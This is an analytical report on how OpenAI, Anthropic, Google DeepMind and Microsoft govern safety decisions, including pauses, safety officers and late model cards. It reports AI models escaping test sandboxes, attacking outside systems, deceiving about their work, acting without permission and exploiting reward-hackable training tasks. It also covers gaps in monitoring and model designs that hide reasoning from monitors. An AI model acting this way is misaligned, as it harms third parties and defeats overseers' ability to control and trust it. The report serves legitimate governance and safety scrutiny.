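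The pause therefore ended, but the public learned of this late. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that evaluates AI safety, had reported several new vulnerabilities from their pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

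It is hard to tell whether 11 days was long enough. The agents' escapes show that OpenAI tested its systems seriously, and also that it had been training frontier models behind defences with serious flaws. OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases on 28 September, three days before the restart. The guidelines would have given the head of safety a veto, but the reports do not say whether OpenAI applied them or who approved the restart.

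### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In the same month OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said this was because the model was deceptive about its own work and tended to carry on without permission. On 1 September OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model so far, largely because it respected restrictions and stayed within what users had authorised, and the new model was worse in this respect.

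Jain's explanation suggests that her teams' findings were important to the decision, but not that she made it. Under the framework, the chief executive or his designee decides on releases, and the accounts do not record whether Chen, Greg Brockman or Altman wanted to go ahead. OpenAI attributed the decision to the model's behaviour rather than to an outside incident. The company gave up a whole release, although it has not said how much revenue it expected from it. In mid-November it still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

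Product executives also had reasons to dislike this model. A customer who asks an agent to edit a database wants it to report its changes accurately and make no others without permission. Because customers might have found the model unreliable, the decision to withhold it is weaker evidence that safety can prevail over commerce. Murati's teams faced a harder choice over GPT-4o, which staff had provisionally judged safe and the company badly wanted to show before Google's conference.

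OpenAI was releasing powerful models again by November. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding and exploiting security flaws and has a Critical cybersecurity rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, including 588 previously unknown ones.

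OpenAI released a model built for dangerous work and withheld a more general one that behaved badly. This makes some sense, because choosing customers carefully can reduce the danger of misuse but does much less to protect against a model that misleads its users.

### Safety staff or public pressure

These decisions could mean that a safety team inside research can stop a commercial release, or that OpenAI acted only after its failures had become public. The evidence for each explanation is stronger in some cases than in others.

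Public failure is the best explanation for the two-week pause. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after the attack on Hugging Face. It is not known whether safety staff had already asked for wider coverage, but if they had, their managers had not provided it in time.

The partial halt on Astra resulted more from OpenAI's own procedures. The company had defined the Critical threshold in 2025, and its tests later suggested that a model had crossed it. OpenAI would have had to respond even without the July attack, though perhaps less strictly. The September pause also followed an internal alarm, but OpenAI had built much of the alarm system in response to the July attack.

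OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra best supports the idea that safety staff could prevent a launch. But the company made that decision amid intense public concern about AI, shortly after Altman endorsed slowing frontier research. A launch that went wrong that autumn would have been extremely embarrassing. That pressure may have made Jain's findings more persuasive without anyone having to overrule her colleagues, so safety work and public scrutiny could both have been necessary to stop the release.

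The present arrangement would be easier to judge if OpenAI published what the advisory group recommended in each case and what management did in response. The company keeps internal records of the group's decisions and reasoning. A few examples of executives accepting an unwelcome recommendation in a quieter year would be much stronger evidence for the arrangement.

### What safety staff could not secure

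Some safety researchers wanted changes beyond delaying a model. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI later dismissed, had warned colleagues about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to understand. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, so a design that wrote down less of its reasoning would give them less to check.

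In August, Balesni and others proposed that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning from people. Balesni discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, needed to make such a commitment. But the investigation describes no binding promise. Such a promise could have limited the research organisation for years, whereas the training pauses lasted days or weeks.

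The researchers also had limited success in opening the company to outside scrutiny. Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of both research and safety, wanted to keep METR and similar groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack properly. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. Glaese had legitimate secrets to protect, but an executive responsible only for safety might have allowed more access.

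OpenAI dismissed the three researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. It resumed frontier training the same day, probably by coincidence, since the leak investigation had been going on for weeks. Investigators had asked to see the researchers' Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt and all three researchers deny leaking confidential information.

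Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious grievance, and OpenAI says it did not punish anyone for speaking out. But if he is right about his colleagues, the advisory group and the board will hear less from the people best placed to notice the next problem.

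## Anthropic: a safety officer separate from the engineering chief

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whose duties include approving important decisions about training and releasing models. Until October 2024, the RSO was also the company's chief technology officer. Anthropic's chief science officer then took over as RSO, and different people have held the RSO and CTO posts since. The CTO now runs engineering.

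### How Anthropic divided the CTO's job

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and promised in it to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, was both CTO and the first RSO. He therefore had to build the company's technology and also judge whether it met the safety rules. Employees reported suspected breaches of the policy to him by default. Anyone who distrusted him could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, dealt with such complaints.

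Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, replaced McCandlish as RSO in October 2024. That month, Anthropic admitted that it had broken some of the policy's requirements during the first year. Anthropic (2026) lists the breaches in its public history of the policy. One round of tests finished three days late, for example, and some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought the breaches had created very little risk. It blamed them on inflexible rules and poor tracking of compliance, and did not mention McCandlish's two jobs.

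McCandlish also gave up the CTO job in October 2025, when Rahul Patil joined from the payments company Stripe. Anthropic put Patil in charge of engineering for its products, compute, infrastructure, inference (running trained models for users), data science and security. McCandlish became chief architect, continuing to lead pre-training and taking on research productivity and reinforcement learning infrastructure. Patil apparently reports to Daniela Amodei, who welcomed him in the announcement.

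Patil's job is broader than that of OpenAI's CTO of compute because it includes product engineering and security. But he does not lead the training of new models, which McCandlish continued to lead after Patil replaced him as CTO.

Security is the part of Patil's job that matters most to the safety policy, which requires protection against the theft of model weights. The RSO has to make sure this work gets enough resources, but the security engineers work for Patil. If the RSO thought the team was too small, he would have to persuade Patil, go to the chief executive, or refuse to approve a model until the problem was fixed.

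A practical argument for putting security under the CTO is that security engineers have to change the same servers, networks and internal tools that the infrastructure teams run, and one manager can order both to cooperate. The disadvantage is that Patil also answers for product engineering, so he has to decide how many engineers to take off new features when security needs them, and in 2026 he had to move many.

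### The officer's powers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives the RSO six main duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, and oversees how the company carries it out. He also approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and handles reports of possible breaches.

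The most important formal decisions concern Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each one, the company describes how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what protections it has, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's specialists write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the colleagues' comments then go to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the RSO. The two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the development and deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors.

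The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Such an argument could justify almost any release in a competitive market, so the extra approval makes sense.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Approving a Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | Chief executive and RSO |
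| Approving a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Board and trust must also agree |
| Changing the policy | Chief executive and RSO propose; board approves after consulting the trust |
| Ordering an outside review of a report | The trust can require one |
| Choosing the outside reviewers | Anthropic selects them after consulting the board; the trust must approve |

The rules for an individual launch are less precise. Anthropic does not have to produce a full Risk Report for every new model, but if it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already publicly assessed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy does not set out an approval procedure for that analysis as it does for Risk Reports. The RSO has a general duty to approve relevant releases, and because he interprets the policy, he has a large say in which releases are relevant.

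The policy also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between Amodei and the RSO. It seems to require both to approve, which would let the officer block a plan that the chief executive wanted. That would be a stronger power than OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group. But the policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, a refusal might only delay a release until a successor approves it.

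### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They must have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to him. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to protect the employee from retaliation, and to tell the board every quarter about all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly.

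Complaints about the RSO's own conduct must go to at least one board member, which keeps the officer from investigating himself. But that board member need not be independent of management, and both Dario and Daniela Amodei are directors. An employee who thought the RSO and the chief executive had agreed to ignore a danger would probably want to report it to someone else.

Staff can also see much of the evidence. Anthropic must give the complete version of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal deletions to all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, all staff with that clearance were entitled to the complete report. Anthropic said it changed this because some information was very sensitive and the company was growing. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so 200 readers would be less than 4% of staff. With that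 many readers, two executives would still find it hard to hide an alarming result, provided that some of the readers work outside the executives' teams.

The policy also bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. The Superalignment researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 had no such protection. An outside firm must check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the firm does not judge whether the decisions were right.

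### What version 3 changed

Before 2026 the RSO had a simpler rule to enforce. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI explains that in the original version, Anthropic promised to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before the matching protections were ready.

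Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

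The new policy still requires delays in some circumstances. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if all its leading competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Version 3.1, published in April, made explicit that the company may also pause in other circumstances.

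In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The Risk Reports do make the company explain itself in more detail, and it must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with nonbinding goals and grade its own progress toward them.

The rewrite requires the RSO to use judgement where the old policy had a prohibition. Suppose a new model is ready but its protection against theft is not. Under the old policy, the officer could have told Amodei that the rules forbade a release. Now the two of them have to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits, and Amodei can point out that a rival will release a similar model next month. An officer with good judgement could use this freedom well, since a fixed rule can be wrong. But he has less support from the rules when he disagrees with his chief executive, so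 his independence matters more than before.

The same two people also propose changes to the rules they apply. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after the rewrite. Some revisions gave outsiders more power. In April the trust gained the right to request external reviews and to approve the reviewers. Other revisions changed the company's definition of a model that can automate AI research. That definition determines when Anthropic must seek an outside review of a heavily redacted report.

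Anthropic had reason to keep working on that definition. In February it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The July revision clarified that a model does not cross the threshold just by greatly speeding up researchers' work, so long as the overall rate of progress stays steady or slows. That definition is defensible if the aim is to identify runaway progress, but Anthropic both writes it and decides whether its own model has met it.

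### How independent the officer is

Kaplan was still chief science officer in early 2025 and was probably still the RSO in 2026, although the current policy does not name the person in that post. His position is more independent of commercial engineering than McCandlish's was. Patil has to get products to customers and keep them running, so a delayed launch is a bigger problem for him than for Kaplan.

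Kaplan is less independent of research. A chief science officer has strong reasons to want better models, both out of scientific interest and because his reputation depends on them. It is unclear how many research teams he manages. Since McCandlish leads pre-training, Kaplan's conflict of interest is probably smaller than Mark Chen's at OpenAI.

Kaplan's expertise is an advantage. A risk officer recruited from a bank would find it hard to tell whether a worrying test result came from a dangerous model or a badly designed test, and would have to trust the researchers' explanation, which Kaplan can check himself. As a co-founder, he is also harder to push aside than a recently hired manager, though OpenAI's treatment of Ilya Sutskever shows that a co-founder can lose his influence quickly.

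The people who write Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also have unusually close ties to the executives it restrains. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that Holden Karnofsky had joined the company to work on the policy under Kaplan. Karnofsky was well qualified, having worked on AI risk for years, co-founded one of the largest funders in that field and served on OpenAI's board. But he is also married to Daniela Amodei and once shared a home with Dario.

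Anthropic sets a much higher standard of independence for outside reviewers. Organisations that review its Risk Reports cannot have a financial interest in the company, and their individual reviewers cannot have family or romantic relationships with anyone who works there. No co-founder could meet the first condition, and Karnofsky would fail both if he owns shares. Employees can't be expected to be completely disinterested, but these rules show that Anthropic knows which relationships can distort judgements about risk.

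Some review within the company happens outside the RSO's office. In 2025, in what Anthropic called a pilot, its Alignment Stress-Testing team and the evaluator METR each wrote a review of one of its risk assessments, using nonpublic evidence. Anthropic said that both agreed with its conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and that it revised its thinking as a result. The pilot would have better tested the reviewers' influence if they had disagreed with the conclusion.

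### The board and the trust

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. After the share sale, the seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

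Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and chair of the board. If Patil does report to her, the manager above the security team also chairs the board that is supposed to oversee management. As co-founders, Kaplan and McCandlish will share in the founders' vote. This should make Kaplan more secure in his job than an ordinary employee, and gives him another reason to protect the company's interests.

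The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters article published by KSL. Anthropic said that the trust had appointed Narasimhan to the board and that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He should know a good deal about deciding when a risky product has been tested enough. Neither he nor Liddell is known mainly for work on AI safety.

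The committee may advise the board on Risk Reports, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the committee. The RSO deals with the full board and the trust. He does not need the committee's approval for a model, and the policy gives him no right to appeal to the committee if Amodei overrules him.

The trust has more definite powers. It receives regular briefings on training, tests and risks, and it can reject a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Because it chooses most of the directors, it could put pressure on a chief executive who ignored the policy. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and management. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it.

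Critics doubt that the trust would use these powers against the founders. After reading the filing, thezvi argued that the founders could overrule the trust if they had the employees' support. Employees get a special class of shares with votes on certain matters, allocated almost entirely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. He also thought the trust looked like a good general governance body but not one focused on AI safety. His first point matters more for the RSO, because the officer could appeal to the trust in a serious dispute with the chief executive and the trust might still lose.

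### The July 2026 evaluation incidents

Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, all involving test environments run by an outside company, Irregular.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in all three, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the usual limits on cyber activity to see what the models could do. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In early August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was supposed to have internet access.

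Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Staff built a system that blocks a model's escape attempts before the model can carry them out, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual check. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training environments to allow time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its barriers (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

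The decision to stop testing hurt safety as well as research, because the RSO and the chief executive rely on these tests when they judge a model. A long suspension would have left them with less evidence. Anthropic restarted outside tests once it had new rules for evaluators. By default, the test environment must have no internet connection, evaluators must check this before each test, and their instructions must tell the model what it may and may not attack.

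In early April, Anthropic's security team decided that the danger of attack was growing faster than the company's defences. It directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and researchers took turns away from pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. The company stopped building most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Fortune (2026) also dates the start of the moves to April, so they were not a response to the July incidents, though some summaries could suggest they were.

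This is good evidence that a security team can have real influence under an engineering chief. Patil was responsible for both product engineering and security, so he could probably have moved most of the 150 engineers without bargaining with another executive. Mira Murati had the same advantage at OpenAI when she agreed to delay a launch. The researchers did not work for Patil, so either their managers also cooperated or Amodei must have told them to. Anthropic credited the security team with the effort but did not say who approved it.

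The effort covered Anthropic's own systems well but had a serious gap in how it handled tests, especially those run by other companies. The company watched some high-risk tests as they happened but mostly checked a sample of the records afterwards.

Anthropic also stopped changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month starting in April. Some of the tasks rewarded models for cheating, and the company was producing new tasks faster than staff could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from automated checks as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use.

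To test the effect of such tasks, researchers trained a version of Claude on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model would break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems to get a high score. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The company concluded that the spring clean-up had probably prevented worse incidents. The experiment supports this, although Anthropic ran it on its own models, which may have been able to tell that the systems were simulated.

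There was some disagreement about how to interpret the summer's hacks. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions two possibilities, that the technology was out of control or that the companies had simply been negligent. His argument does not depend on which is true, but the answer affects who should have prevented the incidents. Security and testing staff should catch a badly configured connection, while alignment researchers should deal with a model that attacks real systems to finish an exercise.

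Anthropic accepted some blame on both counts. It said its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, but that it had relied on a single layer of defence when it needed several. It also found that the models had probably explained away evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish their task. It planned an independent review by METR. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that the most worrying behaviour was still hard to find before release.

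Anthropic's August account describes a security team with enough authority to interrupt product work and an engineering organisation that could change direction quickly. It does not mention the RSO, who may have approved the pauses, as his duties would allow, or may have had little to do with them.

### The delay to the next model

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised its standards and wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

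Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to safety and security work. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They made up only about 2% of the company, but many came from teams that would otherwise have been training or running the next model. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, a number Amodei said was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

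Mynavi News (2026), in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, reported that smaller research projects continued after the decision and that Amodei considered a general halt to AI development neither practical nor desirable. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, therefore slightly overstated the decision by describing it as a pause in the model's development.

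Amodei also announced a trial of a 14-day waiting period. When Anthropic finishes training a model that is more capable than any before it, researchers will wait two weeks before using it to help make future models more capable. They may use it for security and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. He wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so that people would have time to study each model before using it to help build the next.

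The decision surprised some of Anthropic's critics. A month earlier, thezvi had concluded from the share filing that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless its competitors did too. He also read the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, and a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to give up some time even if its competitors did not. The delay is easier to reconcile with the filing if the company still intends to automate much of its research and objects only to removing people entirely, which Amodei called "dangerous and ill-advised".

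Six weeks is a short time to solve a difficult alignment problem. Amodei answered this sort of objection by noting that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. Google has continued to release models, including four versions of Gemini 4 since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article openly hostile to Amodei's proposals. According to Deutscher, OpenAI said on the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, so Anthropic may not have lost much ground to its closest rival.

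Other critics disliked the politics. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, thought Amodei was asking for rules that large laboratories could afford and small ones could not. He also complained that Amodei had not considered who would control the regulators. Both objections concern the proposed legislation and could hold even if the training delay were a good idea. Some people had already dismissed Amodei's first essay on slowing down, in September, as marketing for the share sale. A good reputation for safety may well help Anthropic sell shares, but delaying its next product to earn that reputation is expensive.

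Amodei also promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* found no explanation of why Amodei expected to recognise that point, or to stop once he had. Under the current policy, Amodei and the RSO would decide together whether Anthropic had reached it.

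## Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta: safety review inside large technology companies

Google, Microsoft and Meta ran search engines, office software and social networks before they began building frontier models, and much of their AI reaches the public through those products. A safety team that wants to delay a launch may have to persuade the people who run the products as well as the executive who oversaw the model's training. Legal, privacy and policy staff may also be able to delay a launch, and many of them do not report to the technical chief.

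### Google DeepMind's technical chief

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Koray Kavukcuoglu was its CTO until August 2026. According to his profile on Google's website, he led the development of the laboratory's generative models and their "integration into Google's products at scale". He had previously founded its deep learning team and served as vice-president of research.

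In June 2025 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, also made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect. Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, described the job as coordinating the development of future AI products. Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai as architect and, as CTO, to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

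This arrangement could have helped safety staff who disagreed with Kavukcuoglu about a launch, because they could have appealed to Hassabis, who ran the laboratory but not the rest of Google. But Kavukcuoglu would still have had to deliver a model to Pichai for Google's other products, so a serious dispute would probably have reached Pichai anyway.

Kavukcuoglu has reported only to Pichai since 5 August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis had become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory's daily operations as senior vice-president, without the title of chief executive. He also keeps his job as architect, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

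Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would be responsible for "all aspects of model development", for DeepMind's research, and for the Gemini app and developer teams. Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division* quotes the announcement, in which Pichai did not mention safety. Much safety work is research, though, so Kavukcuoglu could easily be responsible for that too. If so, he oversees research, a major product and at least some of the safety staff, much as Mira Murati did at OpenAI.

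Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. He wanted to give up daily management to concentrate on long-term strategy and scientific uses of AI. As chairman of a division inside Google, he may have more time to think about safety but less influence over any particular launch. The announcement did not establish whether he can still tell a CTO to delay one, as a chief executive can.

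Kavukcuoglu also took over at a time when any new head of the laboratory would have wanted to release a strong model soon. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, was well behind its June launch date, and Nolan did not attribute the delay to safety. Google had lost two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares closed 4% lower on the day of the reshuffle.

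Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to start a research company. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. He was talking about research, but delaying a release for safety is the same sort of decision. Pichai has to explain such a delay to shareholders, though a huge company can absorb the cost more easily than a start-up.

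### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, it claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model and what the model's limits are. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to break several public promises.

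| Promise | What Google agreed to disclose |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Safety tests, limitations and results of adversarial testing for each major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses of advanced AI systems |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | How it assesses risks, and whether governments or other outsiders take part |

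The Seoul commitments allowed a company to withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The company was still supposed to share the more detailed information with its home government. This exception could have justified leaving some test results out of the card, but could hardly have justified publishing no card at all.

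On 2 April a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". "Assurance" usually means a check by people who did not do the original work. The spokesperson did not say who had carried out these checks or who had accepted the results. A week later the model card had still not appeared.

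Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that an AI governance expert found the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". A longer report seems to have appeared in late June.

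Google called the March release a "preview" and had scheduled the detailed report for the release of the finished version, so it could reasonably say that the report was not late. But the public had been able to use the model since March, and calling it a preview did not limit what a malicious user could do with it. Results on dangerous capabilities are most useful to outsiders before a model is widely available.

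In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, set a fixed timetable for safety reports, and disclose the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests. These requests suggest that the earlier promises were too vague, since a pledge with a clear deadline would not have needed a new timetable.

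Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its commitments. It added that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had tested Gemini 2.5, which it had not confirmed when Fortune asked in April. Google did not say when those tests took place, so the institute may have tested the model before or after its launch.

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that Google did not make a published safety report a condition of launch. If it had, whoever approved the model would have had to wait for the card or openly break the rule. Google may have tested the model thoroughly, but for three weeks outsiders had to rely on the company's assurance that it had. Fortune's articles do not describe anyone at Google objecting to the release, so the case doesn't show whether a safety team there could stop one.

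The delay is also a little odd. If the results were ready before the launch, as Google's first statement implied, staff should not have needed three weeks to write six pages. They may have been busy with other work, or they may have needed approval from lawyers and communications staff. If they were waiting for approval, the extra reviewers would have delayed the safety document but not the product.

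Google's size or structure was probably not the main cause. OpenAI, a much smaller company, published the safety report for its Deep Research product weeks late and didn't publish one for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed growing pressure on companies to be first and best. She said no one would accept a car or plane whose maker rushed it to market and planned to look into safety later.

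Google has since published cards for many models, including small ones such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The entries give the date of the latest update, so readers can't tell from them whether each card was ready on launch day. The Gemini 2.5 dispute happened while Hassabis still ran the laboratory, so it is weak evidence about how Kavukcuoglu will handle a launch now.

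### Microsoft and the board it shared with OpenAI

Microsoft has developed its own AI and has also put OpenAI's models into its products. Kevin Scott was its CTO when it launched a new Bing chatbot in February 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, headed Microsoft's AI segment in August 2026, according to Daily Sabah. A safety objection could therefore involve the CTO, the head of AI, the product's managers and, for an OpenAI model, OpenAI itself.

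In 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company put its AI principles into practice across its "engineering, research, and policy teams". If so, probably no single technical executive managed everyone responsible for safety. Policy staff usually report to someone other than the head of engineering, which gives them some independence from the launch schedule, but they may depend on engineers to explain what a model can do.

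The Deployment Safety Board added reviewers from outside Microsoft. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI established the joint board's processes in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required them. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or its "downstream deployment", such as Microsoft adding an OpenAI model to Bing. Reviewers investigated what the model could do, drawing on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of releasing advanced systems. Microsoft said several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

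One advantage of a joint board is that an OpenAI reviewer could object to a Bing feature without risking a promotion at Bing. But OpenAI's staff could not order Microsoft's engineers to turn the feature off, so the board could do little more than object unless Microsoft's own managers were willing to wait for its approval.

### The disputed test in India

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, according to the New York Times. He said some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly.

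Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. He considered this typical, as OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down in his experience.

Microsoft denied this at the time. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

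Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Months before the public launch, a user in India named Gupta had a hostile exchange with one version. When Gupta threatened to share screenshots, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt", according to Fortune (2023).

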